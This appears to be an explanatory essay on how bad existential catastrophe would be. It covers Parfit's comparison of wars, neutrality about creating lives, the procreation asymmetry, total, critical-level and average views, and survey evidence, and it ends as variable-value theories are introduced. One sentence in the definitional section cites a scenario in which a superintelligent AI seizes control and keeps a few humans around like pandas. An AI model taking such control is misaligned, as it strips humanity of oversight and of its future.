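# How to evaluate existential risk: lost future lives, the choice of baseline, and uncertainty about how much is at stake

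## What is being judged when we ask how bad an existential catastrophe would be?

An existential catastrophe is an event that wipes out humanity, or leaves it alive but permanently without most of its future. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might be one. Everyone in the debate accepts that killing billions of people would be terrible, but philosophers disagree about what else would be terrible about it. They disagree mostly about how much it matters, if at all, that people who would otherwise have been born never will be.

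Much of the debate goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. Peace is best and the war that kills everyone is worst. Parfit thought most people would say that the bigger loss comes between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed that the loss between 99% and 100% was "very much greater".

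Parfit had in mind the time humanity could have ahead of it. Counting only deaths would reverse his ranking. With eight billion people alive, the war that kills 99% kills 7.92 billion, and killing everyone adds another 80 million, so the gap he called smaller would be 99 times the size of the other. But the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If civilisation is 5,000 years old and its whole possible history were compressed into a day, everything so far would take less than half a second. The rest of that history could still happen through the 80 million survivors.

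Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who measure outcomes by the sum of happiness, would regret the loss of future happiness. Others, who care little about total happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, would regret the loss of what later centuries could have achieved. Both groups must assume that the survivors would recover. If 80 million people live at subsistence level forever and never rebuild, the war that killed 99% has already destroyed most of the future, and killing the rest adds much less.

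Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people think, using 80% dead in place of 99%. Among participants who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, 23% of the British and 19% of the Americans thought the step from 80% to 100% was the larger one. A short reminder that survivors could go on to a long future raised these figures to 50% and 39%, and telling participants that this future would be better than today in every conceivable way raised them to 77% and 67%. Parfit was right about the majority, but they did not seem very attached to their answer. The largest shift came from telling participants that the future would be wonderful, which is itself disputed.

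### Going extinct and being extinct

Suppose a pandemic kills everyone. One person calls this bad because eight billion people die, most of them early and many in pain. Another agrees, but adds that it is also bad because nobody exists afterwards, when people otherwise could have. The first person is judging the process of going extinct, which ends with the last death. The second is also judging the permanent state of being extinct that follows.

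It makes a large difference which of these one counts. If only the process matters, the death of the last person on Earth is about as bad as the death of the person before. If the state matters too, the badness jumps at the end, because that is when the future goes. (Strictly, it jumps a little earlier, once too few people remain to recover.)

To separate process from state, we can imagine an extinction in which nobody is killed. Schubert's team asked some participants about an event that leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children. In Britain, 47% thought the step from 80% to 100% was the larger one, double the share in the version where people are killed. In the United States the share rose only to 29%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*,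 found that people think a painful extinction is worse than a painless one, but on average think both are bad. That suggests many people see something bad in the state itself. The evidence is imperfect, because even a painless extinction could cause the last generation grief, which is part of the process.

### What has to end

The obvious definition of "extinction", a term from biology, is the end of the species *Homo sapiens*. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds two problems with this definition. First, humanity will end at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will become unable to support life, so the worry has to be about ending early. Second, the species could end because our descendants evolve into a new one, which is no cause for concern in itself.

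Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, imagines a harder case, in which there are no human bodies but billions of minds run on computers. These minds are descended from scans of people, and each has a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. Many of us would hesitate to call that extinction. Mogensen thinks whether it counts as extinction depends on why one cared about survival. Someone who wants to conserve humanity as it is will look for likeness in mind and body, while someone who cares more about which values govern the future could accept very strange descendants, so long as they became strange for the right reasons. The useful sense of "extinction" is therefore the end of humanity with no successors that count as its continuation, and people can reasonably differ about which successors count.

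"Existential catastrophe" covers more than extinction. The usual definition, given by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2013, is the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the "permanent and drastic destruction ..." (quoted in Thorstad 2023, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*). The second half includes outcomes that people survive. Greaves's examples include a war after which a much smaller population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds, and a world dictatorship that nobody ever overthrows. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) adds the case of a superintelligent AI that takes control and makes the future nearly worthless, but keeps some humans around, much as humans have kept giant pandas. On this usage, human extinction is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for an existential catastrophe. It isn't sufficient because a successor species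 might carry on everything that mattered.

Greaves's working definition counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This kind of definition can't settle how bad extinction is. As she points out, it picks out terrible events only if premature extinction is terrible. Some people deny that it is, perhaps because they think humans harm other animals so much that an early end would be an improvement. They could still consider a permanent dictatorship a catastrophe, but they would need a different standard for calling it one.

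### Ranking outcomes

How bad an outcome would be is a separate question from what anyone must do about it. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, illustrate the difference with a child who asks a passer-by to wade into a shallow pond for her football. Her joy might outweigh the wet clothes, so that wading in has the better result, but one could still think the passer-by is free to walk on. Parfit's comparison is about how bad outcomes are. Philosophers call a theory that ranks outcomes from better to worse an axiology.

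The outcomes being compared are whole histories of the world that share our actual past and differ in whether humanity goes extinct by some date. Because they share that past, the comparison doesn't depend on whether human history so far has been worth it. Someone could think the past held more misery than joy and still expect the future to be good, or the reverse. Mogensen counts every being whose interests matter morally, so the comparison also includes how animals are treated over the coming centuries.

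Ranking histories requires some measure of what happens in them. The usual measure is welfare, which is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. A life with welfare above zero is worth living, and a life with welfare below zero is bad enough that it is not. When two outcomes contain exactly the same people, we can compare welfare person by person. We can never do this when comparing extinction with survival, because one history contains people whom the other lacks. A theory that can rank outcomes containing different people, or different numbers of people, is called a population axiology.

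The simplest way to rank outcomes is the total view, on which an outcome is better if it contains more total welfare, regardless of who has it. In *Population axiology*, Greaves writes this total as the number of people multiplied by their average welfare. Ten billion people at welfare 50 have a total of 500 billion, and twenty billion at the same level have 1,000 billion, so the larger world is better. By average welfare, the two worlds would tie. When the number of people is fixed, the total and the average always give the same ranking, so we can learn little from ordinary moral choices about which to use when the number changes.

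People who work to prevent a catastrophe can make extinction somewhat less likely, but they can't guarantee survival. The standard way to compare such chances is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3. Similarly, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people saves ten in expectation, so by this rule it is ten times as good as saving one person for certain, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

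Many people do not seem to judge extinction this way. Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should become the highest priority of governments and society. The median American answer was 30%, while their median estimate of the actual chance was 5%. In a later experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected-value reasoning did not move extinction up people's list of priorities. These results could mean that people distrust this reasoning, or that they accept it but don't think the loss is all that large.

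Expected value also matters to how we define "existential catastrophe". Suppose the term means whatever actually causes the loss of most of the future's value. Then someone who lives through the start of a world dictatorship can't be sure they have witnessed one, since the regime might fall after twenty years. Helping a stranger across the road could turn out to be one, if it leads through a freak chain of events to a dictatorship a century later. Greaves finds that result "arguably a little strange", though not obviously a problem, and suggests that it may be more natural to define an existential catastrophe as a loss of expected value. The dictatorship would then count from the day it looks permanent, and helping the stranger would not count.

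### The argument in four steps

With these terms in hand, the case for treating existential catastrophe as far worse than the deaths it causes is short:

1. If humanity avoids catastrophe, the future could hold very many people.
2. Their lives would, on the whole, be good.
3. It is a loss if those people never exist.
4. So even a small cut in the risk of existential catastrophe has very large expected value.

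Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley estimate the value of reducing extinction risk using numbers they regard as cautious. They assume a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, which makes 10<sup>17</sup> people, and a 0.1% chance of that many is 10<sup>14</sup>, or 100 trillion, expected lives. They then borrow an estimate that a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids would reduce the chance of an extinction-level impact this century from one in a million to one in two million. That reduction would save one two-millionth of 100 trillion lives, which is 50 million expected lives at $400 each. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) puts the cost of saving a life with antimalarial bed nets at around $4,000. Bostrom's better-known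 estimate, that cutting existential risk by one-millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, also multiplies a small reduction in risk by a very large number of future lives.

Each step is open to question, starting with the moral premise in step 3. One can ask whether it is a loss when someone who could have lived never does, and if so, for whom. Many people accept some version of the principle of neutrality, on which adding a life worth living makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley concede that the case for reducing extinction risk "hangs on our moral view". Step 2 is partly a forecast and partly a moral judgment about how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. Late in his life Parfit wrote that our descendants might make the future very good, but as Mogensen remarks, this is a much weaker claim than that they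 will.

It is also unclear what the catastrophe should be compared with. Suppose a war ends humanity in 2050, but a pandemic would have done the same in 2060. Should we compare the war with the billion years Parfit had in mind, or with the ten years that would actually have followed?

If people alive today remove one threat, they may have secured only the chance to face the next one, rather than the full ten million centuries. Thorstad accepts something close to the total view for the sake of argument, but still thinks that common calculations inflate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude. The size of the future is also hardly known. Greaves and MacAskill list scenarios that range from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>45</sup> future lives, and it is not obvious how useful an average over such a range is.

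The last question is whether expected value is the right decision rule when the chance of making a difference is one in two million, or one in a trillion, and the same money would save someone for certain.

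## Is it a loss if people who could have lived never exist?

The simplest reason to say no is that there is nobody to suffer the loss. Suppose a virus leaves everyone sterile and humanity dies out over the next century. This harms many people, including those who wanted children and those who grow old with nobody to look after them. The people who would have been born in 2300 are not among them, because they never exist, so they never miss anything and have no complaint.

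In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson put this thought in a slogan, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Everyday judgments often fit it. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* retells a story by the philosopher John Broome about a couple who decide to stay childless because their own lives will go better that way. Many people think the couple did nothing wrong, and don't see the happiness the child would have had as a moral reason that the couple's interests outweighed. In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) gives another example. Safer roads save some people from an early death, and many of them go on to have children who would never have existed otherwise. When we ask what safer roads are worth, most of us don't think to count those children.

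### Better for whom?

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) sets out the two premises of one argument that it is not a loss if possible people never exist. The first is that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. The second is that it can be better for someone only if that person exists in both outcomes. A happy person we could add to the world exists in only one, so adding her isn't better for her, and if it makes no difference to anyone else, it isn't better at all. This is a person-affecting view, on which the only effects that count are those on people who already exist or will exist whatever we do.

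But the premises also cover miserable lives. A child who would live for two years in constant pain also exists in only one of the outcomes, so the premises imply that creating him isn't worse for him. *Reasons and Reproduction* states that if benefiting and harming are comparative, one cannot benefit or harm people by causing them to exist. It is very hard to believe that creating the child in pain doesn't harm him. One fix is to say that existing can be worse for someone than never existing, but never better. This looks ad hoc, though Caviola's team think the philosopher Jacob Nebel has shown it to be much more defensible than it seems.

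The main difficulty is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. Suppose a woman can conceive now and have a child with lifetime welfare 3, or wait a few months and have a child with welfare 5. These would be different children, from different eggs and sperm. If she doesn't wait, her child can't say that waiting would have been better for him, because then he would never have existed. The person-affecting view therefore implies that it isn't better for her to wait, though most people think it obviously is.

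The problem gets worse over longer periods. A country's energy policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so after a couple of centuries hardly anyone alive would have existed under a different policy. If the policy leaves people in the twenty-third century poor, it is worse for almost none of them. The same applies to existential catastrophes that people survive. After the first few generations, the subjects of a permanent world dictatorship would not have existed without it, so it would not be worse for them as long as their lives were at least barely worth living. Someone who adopts the person-affecting view in order to worry less about extinction must also be fairly unconcerned about the dictatorship's effects on these later generations.

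A common reply is that a life can be good for someone without being better for them than non-existence. A person at welfare 5 has a good life, and we can see that without comparing it to her never existing. This lets us say that the woman should wait, because the child she would have later would have a better life than the child she would have now. It also suggests that the goodness of a life is a reason to create it, even when the alternative is to create nobody. *Reasons and Reproduction* describes a "two-tier" view that accepts this reason but treats it as weaker than the reason to help someone who exists anyway.

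People who want to keep Narveson's slogan can resist this last step. The philosopher Johann Frick argues that our reasons to give people welfare are conditional on there being people to receive it. Similarly, if I make a promise, I have a reason to keep it, but that gives me no reason to make promises just so that I can keep them. In the same way, if there is going to be a child, it is better that it be the one at welfare 5, but this gives us no reason to create a child. I think this is the best version of the "no" answer, because it handles the non-identity problem and doesn't depend on anyone being worse off.

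### Adding one person

The principle of neutrality, that adding a life worth living makes an outcome neither better nor worse, therefore does not depend on the person-affecting view. Its defenders usually also hold that adding a miserable life makes an outcome worse. Together, these claims are called the procreation asymmetry. *Neutrality about creating good lives* (Steele, 2022) describes the asymmetry as a neutral range of welfare that starts at zero and has no upper limit.

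Broome objects that neutrality doesn't fit with other things we believe. The objection can be illustrated by comparing three outcomes for two people, whom Mogensen calls Afryea and Beom-seok. Afryea has lifetime welfare 5 in all three. Beom-seok never exists in (5, –), has lifetime welfare 5 in (5, 5), and has 6 in (5, 6).

Suppose that "neither better nor worse" means "exactly as good". Then (5, 5) and (5, 6) are each exactly as good as (5, –), since each only adds a good life, so they are exactly as good as each other. But they contain the same two people, and (5, 6) is better for Beom-seok and no worse for Afryea, so (5, 6) must be better than (5, 5).

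The usual solution is to say that (5, –) and (5, 5) are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. We seem to need this idea elsewhere. Someone might think that a career as a violinist is neither better nor worse than a career as a doctor, and still think so after hearing that the doctor's salary is £10 higher than they had thought. If the careers had been equally good, the extra £10 would have made the doctor's career better. If we treat added lives this way, (5, 5) and (5, 6) can both be incomparable with (5, –), while (5, 6) is better than (5, 5).

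The repair has a price, which shows up when we compare (5, –), (5, 1) and (4, 4):

1. By neutrality, (5, 1) is not worse than (5, –).
2. (4, 4) is better than (5, 1), because the same people have more welfare in total and share it equally.
3. So (4, 4) is not worse than (5, –). If it were, (5, 1), which is worse still, would be worse than (5, –) too.

Yet Afryea is worse off in (4, 4) than in (5, –), and the only other difference is an addition that was supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because it can neutralise bad things that accompany it. He thinks it would do so on a large scale. Global warming will probably make the population much larger or much smaller, so anyone who believes in neutrality would have to conclude that warming "is probably not bad, but neutral".

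This makes neutrality much less appealing. If added lives can cancel harms to everyone else, we can't evaluate safer roads by counting only the people saved and ignoring the children they later have, as neutrality was supposed to allow. Broome rejects neutrality partly for this reason.

Steele thinks neutrality about adding people doesn't have to be so greedy. If we compare outcomes with the same population by total welfare, newcomers can cancel a loss only if their combined welfare exceeds it. A newcomer at 2 can cancel Afryea's drop from 5 to 4, but a newcomer at 0.5 cannot. This helps when a policy adds a few people, but much less when the newcomers are the whole future of humanity, since trillions of people with lives barely worth living could cancel almost any loss to the people alive now.

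### Can neutrality avoid being greedy?

The result about (4, 4) is odd because we expect a bad change plus a neutral change to add up to a bad change. Frick called this the decomposition principle in 2017, and he and several others reject it. Rabinowicz (2009) also argues in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* that neutrality survives Broome's criticisms if we interpret it correctly. This position is consistent, but its defenders have to accept that an outcome can be worse than another for everyone who exists in both, and add only neutral lives, without being worse overall.

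In 2022 Frick proposed a different reply, which would let us say that (4, 4) is worse than (5, –). He suggests that an outcome's value can depend on which other outcomes were available. If the only options are (5, –) and (5, 1), (5, 1) isn't worse. If (4, 4) is also available, choosing (5, 1) is unjust to Beom-seok, who could have had 4, and that injustice makes (5, 1) worse than (5, –). The three steps above then fail because the first is false when all three options are available.

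Mogensen points out that these outcomes could come about naturally, without anyone choosing them. There would then be no set of options and no injustice, and Broome's argument still applies. It would be strange if (4, 4) were worse than (5, –) when someone chooses it but not when it just happens, especially given Frick's explanation, which is that everyone in (4, 4) is worse off than everyone in (5, –). That is true whether or not anyone chose (4, 4).

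### Would extinction be an improvement?

The asymmetry seems to have a much more alarming consequence than greediness. In 2004 the philosopher Nils Holtug imagined the last few inhabitants of Earth deciding whether to have children. If they have them, billions of people will eventually live, and surely at least a few will be miserable. Under the asymmetry, the misery of those few counts against having children, while the happiness of everyone else counts for nothing. So it seems the last inhabitants should let humanity die out.

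Mogensen replies that this argument needs the decomposition principle. The argument counts the miserable lives as bad and the happy lives as neutral, and so counts the sum as bad. But anyone who accepts the asymmetry also accepts neutrality, and so already has a strong reason to reject adding up value this way. His example adds a third person, Csaba, and compares three outcomes: (5, –, –), (5, 1, 1) and (5, –1, 5). The second adds two lives worth living to the first, so it is not worse. The third is plausibly better than the second, since Beom-seok loses 2 and Csaba gains 4. So the third is not worse than the first, even though it adds someone whose life is not worth living.

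This doesn't mean that happy lives can make up for any amount of misery. If most future lives were miserable, the asymmetry would still give us a reason to prefer extinction. But Holtug's argument was supposed to hold even if almost everyone were happy, and in that case it fails.

David Benatar makes the same mistake in the best-known philosophical case against having children. He argues that coming into existence is always a harm, and concludes that "it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people". He starts from an asymmetry within a single life. Suppose Csaba would have welfare 5 in the first half of his life and –1 in the second. According to Benatar, the suffering in the second half makes existing worse for Csaba in one respect, but the happiness in the first half doesn't make it better in any respect, because nobody would have missed that happiness if Csaba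 had never existed. Existing therefore has a disadvantage and no advantage, so it is worse overall. Every real life contains some suffering, so the argument applies to everyone.

Many philosophers dispute the premises, but Mogensen argues that the conclusion doesn't follow even if we grant them. Benatar says that we should be indifferent between never existing and a life with no suffering, such as one with welfare 1 in each half. But a life of 5 and then –1 seems better for Csaba than a life of 1 and then 1, because he gains 4 in the first half and loses only 2 in the second. If so, it can't be worse than never existing, because the life of 1 and then 1 is no worse than never existing. To avoid this, Benatar would seemingly have to deny that it is ever better for someone to go through some pain for the sake of greater happiness at another time, a trade-off people accept when they go to the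 dentist.

### Can we still call extinction bad?

So far greediness has helped the defender of neutrality by blocking an argument that extinction is good. But it can also prevent a gain from making an outcome better. Neutrality implies that (5, 5) is not better than (5, –). But (5, 5) is better than (6, 1), for the same reasons that (4, 4) was better than (5, 1). So (6, 1) can't be better than (5, –), even though Afryea gains and Beom-seok has a life worth living.

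This affects a popular argument against longtermism. The philosopher Kieran Setiya wrote in 2022 that if neutrality is right, "the longtermist's mathematics rest on a mistake", because extra lives don't in themselves make the world better. We could then return to something close to the common-sense view that extinction is terrible because of what it does to the people it kills. Steele replies using Parfit's three outcomes. Neutrality removes the huge gap between a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone, but it also plausibly makes peace incomparable with extinction.

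For example, suppose extinction would leave the eight billion people alive today with a lifetime welfare of 30 each. Peace would give them 60 each, and 100 trillion people would live after them with 50 each. In a third future, people alive today get 30 each, as they would with extinction, but those 100 trillion later people get 90 each. This third future is surely better than peace, since 100 trillion people gain 40 each and eight billion lose 30 each. But it differs from extinction only by adding good lives, so by neutrality it is not better than extinction. Peace is worse than the third future, so it can't be better than extinction either.

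This problem remains even for someone who says that extinction is bad only because eight billion people die early. The example already counts those deaths, as the difference between 30 and 60, but once the neutral lives are included, that difference no longer makes extinction worse. Mogensen says neutrality "could conceivably" also cancel other reasons for wanting humanity to survive, such as a value in the continued existence of the species. He is right to be careful, because a defender of neutrality might find a way to protect some values from this effect. A defender can also say that killing everyone is wrong whether or not the resulting outcome is worse. That would condemn starting the war, but it is less clear what it implies about extinction caused by an asteroid.

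One way to block the argument is to put an upper limit on the neutral range. If the range ends at 10, adding a life at 5 is neutral but adding a life at 90 makes the world better, so the third future is better than extinction and the argument fails. But this limit weakens neutrality as a defence against longtermism, because the 100 trillion later lives at 50 now make the world better too. Step 3 therefore applies again to any future in which people live well enough.

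Steele has since developed her argument in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, eds., 2025). *Neutrality about Longtermism and Danaë’s Additions*, a student's response to the chapter, describes the same contrast between a neutral range with no upper limit and a moderate one that ends not far above zero. In her 2022 talk, Steele concluded that neutrality offers "no easy escape" from longtermism, because predictions about future people still affect how we should judge what happens to people now. She thinks critics would do better to question longtermists' empirical assumptions, such as the claim that our choices have enormous effects on the future.

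### What people say when asked

Moral philosophers generally treat neutrality as intuitive, and this is a large part of the case for it. Caviola's team tested whether other people share the intuition by asking 157 Americans to imagine adding one person to a world of one million people whose lives are exactly neutral. On a scale where 4 meant that the new world was equally good and 7 that it was much better, ratings averaged 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.08 for an extremely unhappy one. Participants thought the happy person improved the world about as much as the unhappy person made it worse, which fits neither neutrality nor the asymmetry. The researchers had expected the unhappy person to matter more.

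An earlier study by the economist Dean Spears supports the same conclusion. He described a couple deciding whether to have another child, and asked participants whether each of these would be morally relevant: that the child's life would be full of happiness, or that it would be full of suffering. Nearly 75% thought both were relevant, and only 15% thought suffering was relevant but happiness was not.

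There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Caviola's participants gave an average rating of 4.23 to adding a person whose life was exactly neutral, so some of them may have been thinking about something other than how the new person's life would go. A commenter on the forum post *The psychology of population ethics* raises this worry, having found it very hard to get people to set aside the effects on parents and society. Reinstein summarised two evaluations of the study for The Unjournal, which commissions reviews of published research. He reports that one evaluator had only "weak confidence" in the main result and expected answers to change with the options offered. The other objected to using averages to describe what "people believe", since the average of many different moral views may be a view that nobody holds.

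Schubert's team, whose experiments on Parfit's comparison were discussed earlier, approached the question less directly. They surveyed 1,251 people in Britain, then repeated the study with 855 Americans. They used only two of the five conditions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Each participant saw one version of the three outcomes. The table shows the share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was the larger one, again among those who gave the expected ranking.

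| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Catastrophe sterilises people | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Kills people, but survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

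The students look more sympathetic to Parfit than the general public, but partly because a third of the students in the basic version didn't give the expected ranking and so were never asked which step was larger. Among everyone who saw that version, 24% of the students and 19% of the British public chose the second step.

The zebra result is interesting because the researchers picked a species whose extinction would hardly affect humans. They think people focus less on the individual victims when the victims are animals, and so notice the loss of the species. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone was thinking about future zebras having good lives. People may just think it is bad for a species to disappear. The utopia version has a similar problem, because the researchers told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture as well as prevent a happy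 future. Someone who accepted neutrality could still be moved by the loss of culture.

In a separate survey of 183 Americans, the same team asked a question close to Narveson's: whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 out of 7, close to the midpoint. People who said yes were somewhat more likely to think extinction bad, but the correlation was weak, at 0.22. Views on extinction correlated more strongly, at 0.51, with how good people expected the future to be.

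Coleman and colleagues later asked 579 people, in two American samples and one Chinese one, whether extinction within a century would be good or bad, but they did not repeat Parfit's comparison. Between 66% and 70% of each sample said it would be bad, and between 21% and 27% said it would be neither. The reasons people endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. In an undated poster, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues also report that people prefer a small humanity that lasts a long time to a larger one that ends sooner. Many people seem to want humanity to continue for reasons beyond the number of happy lives.

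Surveys can't show whether neutrality is true, because Broome's argument is about whether certain judgments are consistent, and most people could hold all of them without noticing a conflict. But survey results do affect how much we should be willing to give up to keep neutrality. If nearly everyone found it obvious, it might be worth accepting that peace is no better than extinction. The evidence so far is thin, but it suggests that many people don't find neutrality obvious, so its defenders need to rely more on arguments like Frick's than on appeals to common sense.

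## How bad is extinction on theories that count new lives?

Anyone who rejects the principle of neutrality has to say how much value a new life adds, and whether that amount depends on who else exists. Depending on the answers, extinction can be an enormous loss or even an improvement.

Suppose ten billion people are alive now, each with a lifetime welfare of 50. If humanity survives, another 100 billion people will live, each with a lifetime welfare of 30. If humanity goes extinct, it is because nobody has children, so the ten billion still live out their lives at 50. Any loss from extinction must therefore come from the 100 billion people who never exist.

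On the total view, survival adds 100 billion × 30 = 3,000 billion units of welfare, six times the welfare of everyone alive now. Doubling the number of future people at the same welfare level would double the loss from extinction, however large the future already is.

### The repugnant conclusion

The same arithmetic leads to the best-known objection to the total view. Ten billion people at welfare 50 have 500 billion units between them, but 501 billion people at welfare 1 have slightly more, so the second world is better on this view. However good the lives of ten billion people are, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. He imagined people who never suffer but have nothing except "muzak and potatoes". *Population Ethics*, a chapter on utilitarianism.net, points out that almost everyone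 accepts some trade-off between numbers and quality, since eight billion people are better than one person who is slightly happier. But people find it hard to believe that the trade-off has no limit.

Mogensen thinks wild animals may make the problem directly relevant to extinction. Over about forty years, land vertebrate species declined in number by 28% on average, and marine vertebrates by 22%. Without humans, many more wild animals might live. If their lives are barely worth living, then choosing between survival and extinction is partly a choice between fewer good lives and a huge number of poor ones. In the example, a little over 3,000 billion extra animals at welfare 1 would be enough to make extinction better. But it isn't clear that extinction would mean more animals in the long run, because perhaps only our descendants could save other species when the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

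The main reply is that we can accept the repugnant conclusion. Zuber, Venkatesh, Tännsjö and 26 colleagues (2021), in *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?*, agreed that implying this conclusion is not enough to show that a theory is inadequate. The signatories were philosophers, economists and demographers who disagree about which theory is right. Their statement doesn't make the conclusion easier to believe, but it means a critic of the total view needs to offer something better.

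One could also measure welfare differently. Mogensen describes a version of the total view that gives each life two scores, one for higher goods such as autonomy and artistic creativity, and one for simpler pleasures. We compare totals of the higher goods first, and look at the simpler pleasures only to break a tie. Lives with a great deal of the higher goods are then better than any number of lives with only muzak and potatoes. An obvious worry is that the tiniest amount of a higher good would outweigh any amount of simple pleasure. The philosopher Jacob Nebel revises the view so that the higher goods take priority only if the difference in them is larger than some fixed amount.

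### A threshold for new lives

Critical-level views avoid the repugnant conclusion by setting a welfare threshold above zero. A new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above the threshold, and makes the world worse if its welfare is below it. To value a population, we subtract the threshold from each person's welfare and add up the results.

With a threshold of 20, each of the 100 billion future people adds 10 units, so survival makes the world better by 1,000 billion units. If we raise the threshold to 40, the same good lives each subtract 10, and survival makes the world worse by 1,000 billion. Whether survival is better than extinction therefore depends on the threshold, and the gap between the two results grows with the number of future people.

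A threshold of 20 rules out the original repugnant conclusion, because each life at welfare 1 now counts as −19. But a similar conclusion arises for lives just above the threshold. Ten billion people at welfare 50 are worth 300 billion units, while 301 billion people at welfare 21 are worth 301 billion. That may not seem repugnant if a life at 21 is quite good, which is a reason to set the threshold high. But *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) calls a high threshold a "double-edged sword".

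The threshold also leads to what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to add miserable people than happy ones. With the threshold at 40, adding a billion people at welfare −10 subtracts 50 billion units, while adding our 100 billion people at 30 subtracts 1,000 billion, so adding the miserable people is better. This seems at least as hard to accept as the repugnant conclusion, and any threshold above zero leads to it. With a threshold of 20, for example, we get the same result if the 100 billion people are at 10.

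Critical-level views also have odd implications for animals. If most wild animals have lives below the threshold, the world would be better without them, and the damage humans do to wildlife would no longer count much against our survival. Some defenders of these views would use a lower threshold for species whose members have less sense of their own past and future, and a threshold of zero for animals that live only in the present. Mogensen objects that this brings back the repugnant conclusion, since for any population of flourishing humans, a large enough population of ants with lives barely worth living would be better.

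### Average welfare and the ancient Egyptians

On the average view, the value of a population is the average welfare of its members. If we count only people alive now and in the future, the average is 50 with extinction and about 32 with survival. So survival is worse on this view, even though all of the 100 billion extra lives are worth living. The average view also implies the sadistic conclusion, because adding a billion people at −10 instead of those 100 billion would lower the average only to about 45.

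But the average over everyone who ever lives also includes past people. Suppose there were 110 billion of them, and their lives were hard, with an average welfare of 10. The overall average is then about 13 with extinction and 21 with survival, so survival is better. If past people's average welfare had been 30 instead, survival would lower the overall average from about 31.7 to 30.9, and would again be worse. Survival is worse whenever past people's average welfare is above about 28, even if the present and the future are the same.

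That seems absurd, since nobody thinks we should consult historians of the Bronze Age about whether humanity's future would be good. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears 2023) traces this objection to the philosopher Jeff McMahan in 1981. It is now called the Egyptology objection, after Parfit's version, in which the absurd implication is that research in Egyptology could affect whether it is good to have a child.

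A defender of the average view could ignore the past, but people who live at different times would then average over different populations and could hinder each other. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give an example with two people, A and B, who both want to raise the average from their own time onwards. A first creates either someone at welfare 0, who will be dead by the time B chooses, or someone at −1, who will live later. B then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

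If A creates the person at 0, B ignores that person and creates the one at 6, which gives A an average of 3. If A creates the person at −1, B has to include that person, so B creates the three people at 5 to offset the bad life, and the average is 3.5. A therefore creates the person at −1. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three people at 5, which gives an average of 3.75 for A and 5 for B. Although A and B share the same theory and information, their choices produce a bad life that neither wanted.

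In *The Sum of Averages*, Grill (2023) tries to keep the appeal of averages without making the value of survival depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. He divides time into periods, takes the average lifetime welfare of the people born in each one, and adds up these averages. If our 100 billion people are born over ten periods, survival adds ten averages of 30, or 300, whatever happened in the past. Doubling the number of periods would double this total, but doubling the number of people in each period wouldn't change it. This fits the common thought that humanity should last a long time and live well but needn't be especially numerous.

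Tarsney and colleagues reply that irrelevant people can be far away in space as well as in time. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child had no more reason to consider the Egyptians alive in her own day than we do. They also show that Grill's view can favour a change that makes everyone worse off. Suppose two people at welfare 21 and 31 are born in the first period, and one person at 11 in the second. The averages are 26 and 11, for a total of 37. Now suppose that the person at 21 is born in the second period and that everyone loses one unit of welfare. The averages become 30 and 15, for a total of 45. The total has gone up, although the same three people exist and all of them have worse lives. This seems to me a much more serious problem than the objection about distant Egyptians, because it doesn't depend on who gets to exist.

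### Does a larger future make extinction worse?

Variable-value theories, which the philosopher Thomas Hurka introduced in 1983, are a compromise between the total and average views. They multiply average welfare by a number that grows with population size, but more and more slowly and never past a ceiling. They can closely resemble the total view for small populations, and they resemble the average view for large ones.

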